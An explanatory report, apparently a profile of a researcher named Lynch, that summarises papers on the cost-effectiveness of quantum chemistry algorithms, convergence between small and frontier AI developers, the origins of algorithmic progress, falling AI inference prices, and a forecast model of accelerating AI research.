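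### When quantum computers will pay off in chemistry

FutureTech studies quantum algorithms separately, asking when they will be worth paying for. In *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025), Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues looked at calculations of a molecule's lowest possible energy, which chemists use to search for new drugs and materials. Lynch is the third of eleven authors, and Thompson is the last.

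For large molecules, quantum algorithms need far fewer steps than most accurate conventional methods, but each step costs much more. At cloud prices, a dollar buys one second on about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10¹⁸ operations. It buys only about 10⁵ error-corrected operations on a quantum computer, so each quantum operation costs about 10¹³ times as much.

The size of a calculation depends on N, the number of mathematical functions used to describe the electrons. One widely used conventional method takes about N⁶ steps and the quantum algorithm about N³. The quantum computer is therefore cheaper only if N³ exceeds 10¹³, which means N must be above about 21,500. By the paper's rough conversion, that is a molecule of 1,300 to 5,000 atoms.

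This threshold will move as the hardware changes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that conventional computers improve by 40% a year, project quantum error rates from past trends, and extrapolate the number of qubits from IBM's published plans. They then look for the first year in which a quantum computer could do some calculation more cheaply and finish it within a month. They consider N³ steps the most likely case for the quantum algorithm and N² an optimistic one. The conventional methods in the table run from least to most accurate:

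| Conventional method | Steps | Overtaken if quantum takes N³ | Overtaken if quantum takes N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | N⁴ | After 2050 | 2044 |
| Møller–Plesset, second order | N⁵ | After 2050 | 2038 |
| Coupled cluster (CCSD) | N⁶ | 2044 | 2036 |
| Coupled cluster with triples (CCSD(T)) | N⁷ | 2036 | 2034 |
| Full configuration interaction | 4ᴺ | 2032 | 2031 |

Density functional theory, one of the most popular methods, generally takes only N³ steps, so a quantum algorithm that also takes N³ steps never overtakes it.

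The earliest dates are the most robust. If the quantum algorithm takes ten times as long, 2032 and 2036 in the N³ column stay the same, but 2044 moves beyond 2050. The earliest date also matters least in practice, because full configuration interaction takes so much computation that chemists rarely use it. As of 2024, the largest such calculation was for propane, which has eleven atoms. The forecast also leaves out neural networks, which are already replacing some detailed simulations.

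In November 2026, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took a different approach in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*. They ran conventional calculations on specific molecules and extrapolated when the runs fell short of the accuracy they wanted. For seven test cases, they also estimated how long a future quantum computer would take and what hourly price would make the quantum and conventional calculations cost the same.

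They assumed the quantum computer would cost $7,000 an hour, which is optimistic because reserving a 36-qubit machine costs that much today and these calculations would need millions of qubits. Even at that price, conventional computing was cheaper in six of the seven cases. The exception was FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms involved in nitrogen fixation. The break-even price for FeMoco was between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the conventional calculation, and a separate projection favoured the quantum computer.

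Koh and colleagues argue that forecasts based on size, such as that of Gundlach and colleagues, are not enough to predict which option will be cheaper. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron–sulphur cluster modelled with 36 orbitals (the regions that electrons can occupy), but about 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100, because the conventional method handled the larger system far more easily.

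Koh and colleagues' result also weakens the 2032 forecast. The conventional method they used approximates full configuration interaction by keeping only the most important terms, which avoids most of the 4ᴺ steps. A quantum computer that beats the full method could still lose to this approximation. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Koh and colleagues assume a fixed price and give no dates. If quantum computing became much cheaper than $7,000 an hour, more of their seven cases would favour it.

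## What do Lynch's joint papers say about progress in AI?

FutureTech's surveys cover problems with exact answers, which leaves out AI models. In 2025 Lynch co-wrote three papers on these models and how much of their progress comes from better methods rather than more spending on computing. Hans Gundlach of FutureTech is the first author of all three. Lynch doesn't seem to have given a talk or interview solely about AI, so these papers are the best guide to Lynch's views on it.

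Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A scaling law is a formula that gives the loss as a function of training compute.

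### Diminishing returns for the biggest spenders

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will come close to the leaders, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially. They start from a published scaling law, where L is the loss and C is the training compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Ten times more compute cuts the part above 1.7 by about 30%, so each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

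They then compare a leading company with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both start with that budget, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOPs. Each year, better hardware gives both 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, a rate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold.

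The leader pulls ahead at first. But both losses are falling towards 1.7, and the leader soon has little left to gain. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the moment when the advantage peaks:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The gap in loss is then about 0.20 by the formula. After ten years it falls to 0.09, although the leader now spends about $340 million on a model and the small developer still spends $1,000. With an older scaling law that has an exponent of only 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

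Measured in time, though, the small developer falls further behind. It takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss, so after ten years its model is as good as the leader's was almost five years earlier. Whether the small developer is catching up depends on how much the last small reductions in loss matter.

Most people only want to run a model, and for them the gap closes faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Since a model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute, a user with a fixed budget can soon run the best model available. In support of this, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This is only weak evidence about small developers, because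 the companies that train such models can have large budgets. For training, the gap in Gundlach and colleagues' data looks constant or even growing, though they had to use model size as a rough stand-in for compute.

They also check whether loss tracks useful abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and when they convert losses to scores, the gap again opens and then closes. The leader keeps its advantage for longer if a task needs several correct answers in a row.

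US rules single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and EU rules those trained with more than 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues argue that, because of the convergence, restricting compute may not keep frontier capabilities from spreading, and regulators may have to turn to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. They describe a "governance window", a period when only a few organisations have powerful models. Trusted organisations could use this period to develop safety procedures, but small groups could also accumulate power. Afterwards, many people would share the benefits of AI, and some could gain access to dangerous capabilities such as designing bioweapons.

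The argument assumes that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn in other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns from rewards, so it can gain skills that aren't in the text. This kind of training has mattered a great deal since they wrote. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Competition is another exception. A runner who is slightly faster wins nearly every race, and an opponent can look for situations that a weaker model handles badly.

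Lynch has since worked on a training method of the kind the argument leaves out. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy dates *SAGE* to March 2026 and lists it under Lynch, Thompson, Gundlach, Saraswathy Amjith and Michael X. Wang. In this method, two copies of a model play against each other. The Setter invents a problem and predicts the answer, and the Solver tries to work it out. The Setter earns a reward only if it is right and the Solver is wrong, which pushes it towards problems that are hard but solvable. In one version the problems are Python programs, and running them gives the correct answer. In the other they are mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Models with one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) improved by up to 10% on a mathematics test and 8% on a programming test. Without the opponent, the improvement was 40–70%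 smaller, even though the rewards still came from running the programs. Training on either programming or mathematics also helped with the other.

### Which inventions made training more efficient?

The rate of 2.8 a year comes from a statistical analysis by Ho and colleagues, who include Thompson but not Lynch, of results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a given model size and amount of data count for more each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. By extrapolating, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. They never observed a gain that large in their data and warned that some inventions may help only at large scales.

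In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind this number, which they date to 2012–2023. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the older method's performance. Gundlach designed and ran the experiments, and Lynch is credited with advising, figure design and editing.

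Their first experiments change one component of a small Transformer at a time and compare the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most language models now use the Transformer, a design introduced in 2017. The components include the method of encoding word order, the activation functions and the optimiser, which adjusts the network during training. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Some of the inventions evidently fix the same problems. Including generous estimates from other papers for better data, tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

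The rest might come from gains that grow with scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's efficiency advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements made little difference to scaling.

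Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain by calculation. In 2020 an influential paper by Kaplan and others recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and data should grow about equally. The cost of following the older advice rises with scale. At the compute level they use for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the estimated gains are:

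| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains multiply to a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms are the natural way to divide a product into shares, but any other scale would give different percentages.

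### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Checking that estimate directly would require training an LSTM with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

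Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents matter a lot. If the difference between them were a quarter smaller or larger, and the curve still passed through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also report a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but they change the exponent without adjusting the rest of the formula, which alters the predicted losses even where they have measurements. The first version of the paper gave 6,930, twice the current figure. The statistical fit is very tight, so the main worry is the choice of settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

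The total is compatible with Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years means that the compute needed halved every 11.3 months, which is inside their interval. But the central estimates are further apart than Gundlach and colleagues report. The 22,000-fold figure covers only 2014 to 2023, and a halving every 8.4 months from 2012 would give about 54,000, leaving a factor of 16 unexplained instead of 6.5.

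Estimates differ more sharply for the Transformer itself. Ho and colleagues put its gain at 7.2, and at no more than 46, for budgets of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Their formula assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so it can't capture an advantage that grows with scale. The experiments can, but only by extrapolating from tiny models, so neither method settles how large the gain was.

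Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of progress depend on which algorithm is the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to rise by about 63% a year, only because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the models are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

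### Do small developers get the same gains?

*Meek Models* assumes that the leader and the small developer both gain 2.8-fold from algorithms each year. The later paper, however, concludes that companies with more compute benefit more from new algorithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, it estimates a total gain of only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 1.3-fold a year.

One way to see how much this matters is to leave the leader at 2.8 and give the small developer 1.3. Another is to suppose that both already use well-balanced Transformers, so that only the gains that don't depend on scale are still to come. Those were 2.6-fold in eleven years, or 1.09-fold a year. Neither paper runs these two cases, but the formula in *Meek Models* gives:

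| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gap peaks after | Gap at the peak | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 for both (*Meek Models*) | 3.3 years | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2.8 for the leader, 1.3 for the small developer | 4.7 years | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1.09 for both | 7.0 years | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The gap still closes eventually, because the small developer's loss keeps falling towards the same limit. But it peaks later and about twice as high, and most of it remains after ten years. The middle case is too pessimistic, since $1,000 buys far more than 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Even so, the convergence in *Meek Models* looks much slower if gains depend on scale.

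The case for limiting compute also looks stronger. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if an invention's benefits appear only in large training runs, limits on compute make it harder to discover as well as to use. *Meek Models* had treated algorithmic progress as continuing regardless of spending.

### What a given level of performance costs

Both of those papers are mainly about training, while Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, study the price of running a trained model. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. The token counts came from Epoch AI's records, and the prices, which run from April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived pages of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Counting all the tokens matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token and still expensive to use.

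They then fitted a regression for each benchmark:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They include separate figures for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run them:

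| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too little data | Too little data |

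Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

The last column is their estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year. Competition should keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them, so any fall in price that hardware doesn't explain should come from better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which models they include. When they include every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA score falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year before any adjustment for hardware, and the interval is wide enough to include no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed.

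Prices also fell faster for better models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This may be why other estimates vary so widely. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Its September 2026 estimate, in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster than Any Other Transformative Technology*, is about 13-fold. That is within the interval for the mathematics benchmark and slightly above the interval for the science benchmark, so the two groups' estimates now roughly agree.

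While a fixed level of performance got cheaper, running the best model on these benchmarks got more expensive, by 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost still rises tenfold. The exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark has only five to seven record-setting models. Holding price constant in the regression removes about half the improvement over time on GPQA, and less on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what each test cost to run, because a higher score may simply reflect more spending.

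### How a forecast of runaway progress uses these numbers

Both estimates of algorithmic progress are now used in the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without any more computers or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which this happens only if AI keeps learning to do more of the research tasks and keeps getting more efficient at the ones it can already do. Efficiency has to grow faster than the research effort behind it, so the ratio of the two growth rates has to be above one.

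Tadepalli estimates the growth of efficiency from four sources, all expressed as continuous yearly rates. The 3.22-fold figure for GPQA in *The Price of Progress*, a rate of 1.17, gets half the weight. The other half is split evenly among Ho and colleagues' estimate (0.99), an estimate for computer vision (0.92), and the scale-independent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (0.09). The weighted average is 0.92. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grows at 0.86, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

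Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within their uncertainties, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the two papers Lynch co-wrote give estimates at opposite ends of its range. The ratio would be 1.36 with the price estimate alone and 0.10 with the scale-independent gains alone.

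Tadepalli took the scale-independent figure from the first version of the paper, which gave a total of 6,930. The revision halved both the total and the scale-dependent part, so the remaining gain is still 2.6-fold.
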